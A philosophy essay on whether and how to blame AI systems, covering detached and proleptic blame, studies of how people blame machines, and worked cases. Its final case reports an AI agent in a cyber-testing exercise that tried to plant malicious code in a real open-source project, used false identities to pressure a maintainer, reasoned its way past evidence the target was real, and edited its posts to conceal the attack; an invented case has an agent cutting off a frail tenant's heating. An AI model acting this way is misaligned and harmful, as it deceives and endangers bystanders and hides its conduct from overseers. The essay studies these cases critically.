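Sometimes it makes sense to stop addressing the wrongdoer. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, discusses a scene from the novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox won't let his wife Margaret and her sister Helen spend a night in his cottage, because Helen has had a lover. Henry once had a mistress himself, and Margaret forgave him. She seizes his hands and tells him furiously that he must see the connection between the two affairs, but he accuses her of blackmail. When she next sees him, she is no longer angry. She returns his keys and says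 she is leaving. Bagley thinks she was angry only while she still cared whether Henry would see what he had done.

If Margaret had gone on silently resenting Henry, Bagley would say that she was still addressing her blame to him but thought it pointless to express it. We can blame people in this way after they have died, or when the drawbacks of confronting them are too great. So the widow's son might want an admission from the insurer's chief executive but never write to him.

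Detached blame doesn't seek an admission from the person blamed, so it is natural to express it to other people instead. Flanders suggests that it may even be more outward than ordinary blame, since much of its point is to vent our feelings or reaffirm values we share. But JoJo's cousin can refuse to dine with him without telling anyone why, and a peasant who despises JoJo would be wise to keep it to himself. Condemning someone aloud makes most sense when the listeners can use what they hear. The widow may want to know that other people think she was wronged, and other customers may want to avoid the same policy.

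Withdrawing from an agent is the easiest response to extend to machines, because it doesn't require the agent to understand anything. Sometimes it is better still to say nothing, as when Kleinbart's wife could tell him she blames him for not loving her, but he is already trying as hard as he can. Flanders also wishes Mason had said more about forgiveness, because we may decide to stop blaming someone for the sake of the relationship even when he is to blame.

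### Proleptic blame

A parent who scolds a small child seems to be doing none of these things. She addresses him, although he may not yet understand what he did wrong. This is Mason's proleptic blame, which is meant to draw him into the moral community. Fricker develops an idea of the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain how it works. Suppose a five-year-old eats the slice of cake that his sister was saving.

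1. The boy doesn't yet see his sister's disappointment as a reason to leave her cake alone.
2. His father says, "How could you? She was saving that!", as if the boy already saw it.
3. The boy wants his father to think well of him, so the reproach stings, and he begins to wonder what was so bad about eating the cake.
4. After enough scoldings of this kind, his sister's disappointment begins to matter to him in itself, and he leaves her cake alone even when his father is out.

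The father's blame can work only because the boy wants his respect. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, also examines how wanting someone's respect helps their blame take effect. JoJo doesn't care what the peasants think of him, so he can't learn anything from their reproaches. He does care what Jo thinks, and he might start to change if Jo told him that torture was shameful. Whether proleptic blame can work therefore depends partly on who blames.

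Altehenger and Menges say in a note that blaming children may sometimes be permissible because of the good it does, but that this doesn't make the blame fully fitting. This seems right about the boy, and it explains why we expect his father to be gentle. A father who sincerely resented a five-year-old for eating the cake would be making a mistake, however much the boy learned from his father's resentment.

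Bagley thinks proleptic blame can be fully appropriate between adults, and he reaches this view by answering a dilemma. If Henry would have accepted Margaret's point after thinking clearly, he only made an error of reasoning, and her hostility seems unnecessary. If he would not have accepted it however clearly he thought, addressing him seems futile. Bagley replies that there may be no settled answer as to whether clear thinking would have led Henry to accept it. His values might lead him to treat Helen as Margaret had treated him, or equally to protect his respectability. Margaret has reason to appeal to him because he could come to agree with her, and reason to be hostile because he could also refuse.

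Bagley sets a limit much like Mason's. He thinks we can properly address blame only to someone who could come to see our point by reasoning from attitudes he already has, which rules out JoJo. But Bagley doesn't require that the wrongdoer would have seen it by trying harder, so he could allow us to address some people whom Mason would consider borderline. He also distinguishes this kind of blame from intimidation and peer pressure, which can get an apology out of almost anyone.

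### Correcting and retraining an AI system

When a user tells a chatbot that it has just taken advantage of somebody, she speaks to it as if it could care. The father does something similar, but the boy changes because he wants his father's respect, and this desire leads him to notice his sister. A language model's readiness to agree with users might play a similar part to the boy's desire. But the models that Kim and Flanigan tested gave up right moral answers about as readily as wrong ones, which suggests that pressure from users doesn't direct them towards the better reason. The two cases are most alike when the system treats later customers better without another reminder.

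Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could change a system more permanently. The system might register people's reproaches and pass them to a human supervisor, who decides whether to alter its priorities. Or it might update itself by learning from a database of reproaches.

If a supervisor makes the changes to the system, the reproach is in effect a complaint to her. She treats the system as something to repair, which is Strawson's objective attitude, and she could make the same changes without blaming it. A system that learns directly from reproaches is more like the boy, because the blame itself produces the change.

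Altehenger and Menges think such a system might even learn better than people do, because it would not give in to weakness of will after learning its lesson and, if well programmed, would not respond by blaming somebody else. But answering back is sometimes the right response. In one of Fricker's examples, someone accuses a close friend of disloyalty, and the friend replies that he is entitled to his own opinions. The accuser may then realise that she was making too much of it.

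As the boy grows up, he learns to dispute unfair accusations as well as to accept fair ones. A system that turned every reproach into a training example would learn as much from a spiteful customer as from the widow. That would be conditioning. It can be very useful, but it doesn't treat the system as a future member of the moral community. Retraining would be closer to proleptic blame if the system could object to a reproach and we were prepared to conclude that it was right.

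### What blaming a machine can achieve

Altehenger and Menges also consider what we could gain by blaming AI systems that are not blameworthy. Their argument has three steps.

1. Blame does several valuable things for us.
2. If blaming a new kind of agent would still do enough of those things, we have a reason to blame agents of that kind, though other reasons may outweigh it.
3. Blaming AI systems would still do enough of them.

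They count many responses as blame, from open anger to calmly unfriending someone online, so their conclusion could be true of detached blame even if it is false of ordinary blame. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

They reject *retribution*, the idea that blame is valuable because it gives the guilty what they deserve. They don't think harming a guilty person is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system, since present systems probably have no painful experiences and it is hard to see how being blamed would frustrate their desires. These objections don't count against detached blame, because we can despise JoJo without wanting him to suffer.

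Blame can also *change behaviour*. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle to building systems that learn from blame in either of the ways described above. Detached blame would change a system only indirectly, because it isn't an attempt to teach the wrongdoer. Condemning the car in a newspaper might embarrass its manufacturer into changing the software, much as public disgust with a dictator might persuade his allies to stop selling him weapons.

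Blame often *starts a conversation* about what someone did. Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have this conversation with the AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT, because those systems could not explain or justify how they reached their decisions. Today's models readily offer explanations, but we have to check whether those explanations are true, as we saw with the insurer's model. People can also discuss a wrong without the wrongdoer. We still talk about American slaveholders and German Nazis because it helps us recognise similar wrongs and avoid committing them. Detached blame keeps all of this benefit, since the people who need to learn from the conversation are the ones taking part in it.

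Blame can also still serve as *protest*. By condemning the car, a pedestrian can insist that her safety matters, whether or not the car understands her. Talbert and Angela Smith earlier made the same point about human wrongdoers who will never listen.

Blame can also *signal* what we value, an idea Altehenger and Menges take from David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. If you angrily object when a colleague tells a racist joke, the victim learns that you are on her side and everyone else learns what you care about. The wrongdoer need not receive the signal, as when we gossip about him later. Altehenger and Menges think that blaming a robot waiter that served white customers first would signal our values in the same way.

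Detached blame serves this function too, but the signal may be weaker when the target is a machine. They argue that blame is informative because it tends to be automatic and is therefore hard to fake. But blame is also informative when it is risky, as when you confront a colleague who may hold it against you for years. A diner who shouts at a robot risks nothing, so the other diners learn less about him. They would learn more if he walked out and lost his table.

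Finally, blame helps us *manage relationships*. Following T. M. Scanlon, Altehenger and Menges point out that we adjust our dealings with employees, charities and even pets when they fall short of what we expect. They imagine an AI system that replaces Stevens, the butler in the novel *The Remains of the Day*. Its owners trained it to prioritize planning the staff's work over searching the internet for bargains, but it begins to put the bargains first. Quarrels break out in the household, and the owners stop relying on the system.

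Withdrawal of this kind is already part of detached blame, so detached blame can still serve this function if the owners are responding to what the system cares about. In another of their examples, a system picks an inefficient charitable programme and its users look for a better system. This counts as blame only if the choice shows that the system cares about the wrong things. Otherwise, it is like avoiding a taxi because it has bad brakes.

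### Whether useful blame is fitting

Someone could accept all this but object that it shows only that blaming the car would be useful, just as denouncing an innocent man might be.

Altehenger and Menges agree that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. They mention List's view that nothing in principle prevents a future AI system from meeting the conditions for blameworthiness, but their main reply doesn't depend on it. People usually say that blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is unfair or undeserved, and it is so because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges think that if blame can't hurt the car, this reason not to blame it disappears, and the benefits may be enough to justify the blame.

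This is a good answer to the complaint about unfairness, at least for systems that blame can't hurt. But blame can also be inaccurate. Suppose villagers despise a long-dead man for a murder he didn't commit. Their contempt is misplaced even if nothing can hurt him now. Similarly, condemning the car for disregarding pedestrians implies that it has some attitude towards them. If it represents them only as obstacles of a certain shape, the condemnation misdescribes what went wrong.

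Misdescribing the car could also undermine the benefits. People who believe the car is ruthless may look for the wrong remedy, and a conversation that starts from a false accusation is a poor way to learn about morality. The pedestrian could protest just as forcefully by saying that the car is dangerous and that its manufacturer should be ashamed.

The functions of blame are more persuasive as reasons to express blame that already fits. If a system like Tesber understands what it is doing and runs people over for profit, detached blame fits it because it is ruthless, not because its victims and other road users need it to be blamed. Their needs are good reasons to express that blame publicly.

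### How people actually blame machines

Many people already blame machines, although philosophers have not settled whether they should. Shank and DeSanti (2018) showed people descriptions of AI failures that had been in the news. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that these participants judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong when the description included a moral violation, but did not judge the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it to be more wrong.

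Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a person, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. People blamed the robot to some extent, but less than the person or the corporation. Nguyen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, but call the levels of blame "relatively similar". Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, add that Stuart and Kneer's participants meant it literally when they said the robot knew harm would occur. So the participants seem to have thought of the robot as an agent that knew the facts, rather than one that had made an innocent mistake.

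Ladak and colleagues then compared different kinds of AI. They recruited 975 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, and showed each one 13 entities from a set of 26, of which 14 were AI systems. Participants rated how morally wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Ladak and colleagues averaged the two ratings into a moral agency score from 0 to 100.

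| Entity | Moral agency score |
|---|---|
| Adult human | 94.28 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 54.58 |
| Roomba vacuum cleaner | 23.20 |
| Plate | 9.33 |

The Tesla scored about the same on moral agency as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. Every AI system scored well below a corporation. People gave these scores even though they thought the systems felt very little, and they rated ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure or pain than a rock. If they blamed ChatGPT for something, they presumably would not expect it to feel remorse, so their blame sounds more like detached blame. But when people thought an AI system could feel more, they also tended to rate its moral agency higher.

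Ungless and colleagues ask whether people also want to punish AI. They ran no experiment, and call for more research on what would satisfy people whom AI has harmed. The studies they review have mixed results. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people held AI systems moderately responsible and wanted to punish them, but were mostly unwilling to give them the money or independence that punishment would seem to require. Participants thought punishment might reform an AI system but doubted that it would work as retribution or deterrence.

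In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program split some money unfairly. People gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. They seem to have been seeking revenge more than trying to change how the computer behaved.

Ungless and colleagues also quote the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who says that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void". They answer that shouting can help victims, even if it achieves nothing else. Mason could agree that it brings relief, but she would add that a void, unlike JoJo, has no cruel will for anyone to condemn.

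Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when an AI system cannot legally bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases involving generative AI. The cases were about criminals faking a kidnapping, a friend passing on an unsuitable weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault, as percentages, among the victim, the user, the AI system, and its deployer (the company that provided it). They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

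Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. They were not noticeably more likely than the others to think that the AI systems they used could plan or feel. Three people happened to start with the same division of fault in the manuscript case and then revised it differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
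| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's fault to the deployer. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and gave the victim and the user much more. Nguyen and colleagues say blame has "leaked" when it goes to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the deployer should take on all the AI's fault, as A assumed, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if everyone's share should grow in proportion, as B assumed.

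None of these studies separates ordinary from detached blame. Shank and DeSanti measured wrongness, Stuart and Kneer measured blame in general, Ladak and colleagues asked about responsibility, and Nguyen and colleagues asked about legal fault. A participant who gave the AI 15% might have wanted it to apologise or wanted the company to delete it. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of blame by asking people who blamed an AI system what they wanted from it and whether a sincere admission would matter to them.

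### Whether blaming the machine protects its makers

The most practical worry about blaming AI systems is that it lets the people behind them escape blame. Ungless and colleagues mention "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is responsible for. They think Air Canada attempted this after its chatbot misled a customer. The airline lost the case, and the ruling held it as responsible for what the chatbot told customers as for what appeared on its website.

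Altehenger and Menges take the worry seriously and make three replies. First, their argument gives us only some reason to blame the system, and the risk of distracting attention from the company may outweigh it. Second, sometimes no person or company is blameworthy, so blaming the system protects no one. Third, even when someone else is blameworthy, it may be important to respond at once. The manufacturer isn't in the room when the robot waiter ignores a black customer, and the other diners may want to show the customer immediately that they object.

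The reply about the robot waiter is the weakest, because the diners could show solidarity by telling the customer that the restaurant should be ashamed of its robot. That would also direct attention to someone who can fix it. The point that nobody else may be to blame is sound but easy to abuse, because a company that has taken few precautions will often claim that nobody could have prevented the harm.

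Shank and DeSanti's result somewhat supports the worry, because the violation made the AI look worse but not its makers. But this doesn't show that people blamed the makers less because they blamed the AI, since they might not have blamed the makers anyway. Ungless and colleagues leave open whether blame is zero-sum, so that blaming one party more means blaming another less.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants divided blame using percentages that had to add up to 100, so any fault they assigned to the AI could not be assigned to the company. One participant gave the AI 65% for deleting the business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it was not directly involved in the deletion. A company might hope for this response. Once the AI was no longer an option for blame, another participant said that "its creator should bear the burden".

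The 73% figure probably exaggerates how often people shielded the company. It rests on the assumption that the company should absorb all the AI's fault, and 25 of the 97 answers concerned the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, in which Nguyen and colleagues gave the company no part in causing the harm. The 27% figure is a fairer measure of how often people shifted blame away from the company.

Even so, that figure is a reason to doubt that we could protect victims simply by refusing to blame machines. When participants like C had to stop blaming the AI, they blamed the victim or the user more than before. So besides saying that the AI is not to blame, someone has to explain what the company did and why it should have done better.

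More than one party can be fully to blame for the same wrong. If two burglars rob a house together, we don't think better of one when we learn about the other. Compensation is different, because the victim should recover her loss only once and somebody has to pay for it. A court can therefore divide the costs among people and companies without deciding whether the AI system was ruthless. If the rest of us call the system ruthless, that doesn't reduce what its makers owe.

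Who hears the complaint matters more than how it is worded. If the widow spends an afternoon reproaching the insurer's model, she may get only a fluent apology, and people at the company may never learn that she was angry. If her son condemns the model in a letter to the insurer and copies in the regulator, the people who trained it on sales targets will still have to answer him, whatever words he uses.

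## Three cases judged from start to finish

To judge an agent that may be morally ignorant, we can ask five questions. Did it know the facts but not that its act was wrong? Could it have realized this by trying harder, starting from what it already accepted? Did it show a bad attitude of its own? Did its upbringing or training damage it? Should anyone express the blame, and to whom? The answers are quite different for an American father in 1952, an AI agent that cuts off a tenant's heating, and an AI agent that deceived a stranger on the internet.

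### The father who educates his son

The father in Mason's example pays for his son's education and not his daughter's. He knows how bright she is and what an education would do for her. Mason says that the father fails to see his daughter's right to reach her potential, which is not a simple factual error. Some fathers of the time may also have made the factual mistake of believing that girls couldn't cope with college, but we can suppose that this one didn't.

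He is clearly a member of the moral community. Mason thinks he did many wrong things that he knew, deep down, were wrong. She doesn't list them, so suppose he promised to pay for his daughter's typing course, spent the money on a fishing boat and told her the course was full. He understood promises and lies well, and his daughter can demand an apology.

The college money is a different case. In 2015 Mason thought he deserved only detached blame for his sexism, but under her 2024 test the verdict depends on what he could have worked out. If his daughter asked why her brother was going to college and she wasn't, and he changed the subject, ordinary blame would be fitting because he avoided the right question. If nobody he knew had ever asked such a question, the 2015 verdict seems more plausible.

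His sexism is his own because it fits his other beliefs about families. He may love his daughter dearly, but he is still sexist.

Mason also sees him as a product of his time, and so as less of an agent. This should weaken the blame only a little. Growing up in his society made it harder for him to see what he owed his daughter, but it didn't damage his ability to weigh evidence or to care about his children.

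That we would probably have done the same doesn't excuse him entirely. Mason gives a good reason for this in discussing the slaveholders. If Jake waits for a bus without knowing that the drivers are on strike, we can cheerfully say that we would have waited too, but we would be uncomfortable saying that we would have whipped slaves and sold their children. Our discomfort shows that we already think badly of the people who did. We may differ from them only by luck, but that doesn't mean there was nothing wrong with them. Similarly, a man today might admit that he would have kept his daughter at home in 1952, but he would hardly say it to her lightly.

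So the father gets ordinary blame for lying about the typing course and detached blame for thinking that his daughter's education mattered less than her brother's. We could blame him fully for both. We also take some of the objective attitude towards him, seeing the same sexism as a product of 1952. The more we see it this way, the less we blame him for it.

Dividing the blame helps his daughter decide what to say to him. She can insist that he admit the lie. She can also tell him what she thinks of his views about girls, but on the 2015 account she has no basis for demanding that he feel remorse for them. She could reasonably begin with the lie, since he can't deny that it was wrong, and being ashamed of it might lead him to think about his views.

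The same distinction may apply to forgiveness. Flanders describes forgiveness as absolving people of blame for things they really are responsible for. The daughter can forgive her father for the lie once he has owned up to it. It is less clear what forgiving him for his sexism would mean while he still sees nothing wrong with it, though reading about the period might make her less angry.

### The tenant without heating

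The second case is invented. A housing company tells an AI agent to close overdue accounts. One tenant, Mrs Hale, is 84, lives alone and is two months behind. The agent's notes record that she has a weak heart, that it is four degrees below freezing, and that a night without heating could put her in hospital. The agent turns off her heating, although it can pass difficult accounts to a member of staff. Accounts it passes on don't count towards its total.

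The agent had the facts, including what the cold might do to her. It could have passed her account to someone else, so it wasn't just following orders. We can now change one detail at a time.

**It notes the wrong and goes on.** Suppose the agent's notes also include the sentence "I should not do this to her". If the sentence expresses a judgement, the agent isn't morally ignorant and ordinary blame fits it. We could check by giving the agent a healthy tenant who is staying with his sister for the winter. If it writes the same sentence about him, it probably adds it to every file.

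If the agent writes that cutting her off is wrong but that closing accounts comes first, Rosen would probably count it as morally ignorant after all, like Bonnie, who took the family's cab. He would blame it only if it judged that, all things considered, it ought not to turn off the heating. Mason doesn't need the judgement to be so explicit.

**The agent notes no concern but agrees when asked to reconsider.** The agent gives no sign that it considered whether it was doing wrong. When we ask it to reconsider the case, without mentioning the cold or Mrs Hale's heart, it says it should have passed her account to staff. If it also passes the full reconsideration procedure, showing that its answer isn't mere compliance, then by Mason's 2024 test it should have known better, and we can blame it in the ordinary way.

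In 2015 she would have given it only detached blame, unless it had some inkling at the time. Rosen compares acting from ignorance to being asleep at the wheel. We might blame the driver for setting off when he knew he was exhausted, but not for what happens after he falls asleep. Rosen would look for a similar earlier lapse here, and there may not be one.

**It still sees nothing wrong after explanation.** Suppose we tell the agent that Mrs Hale could die and that no debt of this size is worth that risk. It agrees that she could die but repeats that her account was overdue. We try more examples and get the same answer. The agent is now an outsider, at least about this wrong, and we can blame it only in the detached way.

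Even detached blame requires the agent to have a bad attitude of its own. We can test the system for one as we tested the insurer's model. If the system cuts off frail tenants as often as healthy ones, it looks indifferent to frailty. If it reliably offered frail tenants a payment plan that also closed the account, it would be giving their safety some weight, though still too little.

The model would deserve less blame if it used to be considerate, as Kleinbart was before he was poisoned, and stopped being so after the company trained it further on the wording of debt letters. But if it was never better, and can still predict what cold does to an old woman, its training gives us no reason to condemn it less.

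Someone should turn the heating back on before anyone decides how to express the blame. In the first two versions, it may be worth telling the agent what it did wrong, provided it will remember when it deals with the next frail tenant. In the third, explaining this has already failed. In all three, the complaint should go to the company, because it let software cut off people's heating without asking anyone.

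Mrs Hale is equally cold in every version, so neither detached blame nor a verdict that the agent is blameless means that she was harmed less.

### The maintainer and the false identities

The third case really happened. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

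In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project whose developers were not part of the exercise. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

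AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

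#### Whether the agent knew the facts

The agent called its targets "personas". If it took them for characters in the exercise, its mistake was factual, since lying to a fictional character wrongs nobody. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the website was probably "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test. It could consistently believe both, because the organisers of an exercise could have set up accounts on a real website. In August AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

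AISI's researchers later tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

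After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Mythos 5 may have known it would be harming a real person and gone ahead, or it may not have considered the harm until it was asked. The second explanation probably applies to many of the runs in which a model attacked, since Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of them, depending on the model.

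Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was not real. It often cited the project's file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it argued that no proper exercise would have it target a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the same convenient conclusion, and Mythos 5 reached that conclusion more often as it got further into the task.

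Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The agent resembles the chief executive who doesn't want to know where the profits came from. But the agent avoided recognising a fact about the maintainer, so this is probably not a clear case of moral ignorance. Mason's account can still cover it, because she thinks much of Blair's factual ignorance was motivated too.

#### Whether it registered a wrong

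Mythos 5's answers come close to recognising a wrong. The researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, whether the attack would harm a real person, and whether it was out of scope. Someone could answer all three correctly without thinking the attack was wrong. But the argument that no proper exercise would target a stranger makes sense only if targeting strangers is unacceptable, and JoJo would not need such an argument to justify hurting a peasant.

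The agent's attempt to hide what it did is weaker evidence. It suggests the agent expected people to object, but someone playing a thief in a game also hides what he is doing.

We still don't know what the agent registered during the original run. The replays began from an edited summary and used a simulated maintainer, so a model that suspected the maintainer was simulated was right. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5. They also admit relying heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

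#### The verdict on the agent

Ordinary blame fits the agent if it could have realised that it was probably deceiving a real person and that it shouldn't. The replays give some evidence that it could have, because Mythos 5's answers improved as the evidence did, which is a better sign than changing its mind under any pressure. But a direct question about harm gives more help than a neutral request to reconsider, and nobody has reported putting Mythos 5 through the full procedure for this kind of wrong. The case for ordinary blame is therefore plausible but unproven.

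The evidence for a narrow kind of disregard is better. When the researchers ran the models through 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% for Claude Opus 5. When Mythos 5 did not try, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's were mainly that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

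The comparison may make the other models look better than they are. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and they may have behaved better for that reason. Astra usually believed the results it received were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Still, Mythos 5's behaviour was not an isolated impulse, so detached blame can fit it for giving too little weight to bystanders when it has a difficult cybersecurity task. Because the researchers tested it only on such tasks, we can't conclude that it would be equally careless of people when doing other work.

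Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks. Mythos 5 could often weigh the same evidence properly when someone asked, so its training may have taught it not to use an ability it still had. This would weaken the detached blame only slightly. If training had damaged the ability itself, Mythos 5 would be rather like JoJo, who trusts the wrong people. The researchers did not have the details of Mythos 5's training, so this account of its effects is tentative.

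Probably nobody is left to reproach in the ordinary way. AISI stopped the run on 28 July, and a new session of Mythos 5 would know about the maintainer only from what we told it. When we talk to other people, including the maintainer, we can still condemn what the agent did. The maintainer may want to hear that the deception was wrong even though it failed.

AISI would be badly placed to condemn only the model, because it admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing filters. Anthropic also has to explain why its model reasoned so badly about whom it was deceiving. Complaints are more useful when they reach these two organisations, because both can change what they do next.

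### How the rival theories judge the same cases

Of the three, Mason discusses only the father, who is nearly the same as Rosen's Smith. The other verdicts below apply each philosopher's general view. They assume that AI systems can have the beliefs and concerns that the view requires, so the rows about AI don't apply for readers who deny this. They also assume that Mythos 5 had no good reason to think the maintainer was fictional. If it had, all these philosophers could excuse it.

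Arpaly and Harman disagree about the father's sexism. Arpaly would excuse him if his evidence supported his belief. Harman thinks that people can be to blame even when their false belief is justified, and that people who know the ordinary facts about what they are doing usually have enough evidence that it is wrong.

| Case | Rosen and Zimmerman | Arpaly and Harman | Mason | Markovits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
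| Father lies about the course | Blameworthy if he was fully aware that he shouldn't | Blameworthy | Ordinary blame | Ordinary blame |
| Father saves only for his son | Blameless | Harman: blameworthy. Arpaly: blameless if his evidence supported his belief | 2015: detached blame, weakened by his time. 2024: ordinary blame if he could have worked it out | Ordinary blame if he cared too little about his daughter's future |
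| Heating agent notes the wrong and goes on | Blameworthy if it judged that it ought not to, all things considered | Blameworthy | Ordinary blame | Ordinary blame |
| Heating agent agrees on reconsidering | Blameless without an earlier knowing lapse | Blameworthy if it cared too little about the tenant | 2015: detached blame. 2024: ordinary blame | Ordinary blame if it cared too little |
| Heating agent still sees nothing wrong | Blameless without an earlier knowing lapse | Blameworthy if it cared too little | Detached blame if the disregard is its own | Ordinary blame if it cared too little |
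| Mythos 5 deceives the maintainer | Blameworthy only if it knew it was doing wrong, or knowingly misled itself | Blameworthy if it cared too little about whom it might hurt | Ordinary blame if it had an inkling or should have known; detached blame for its disregard of bystanders | Ordinary blame if it cared too little |
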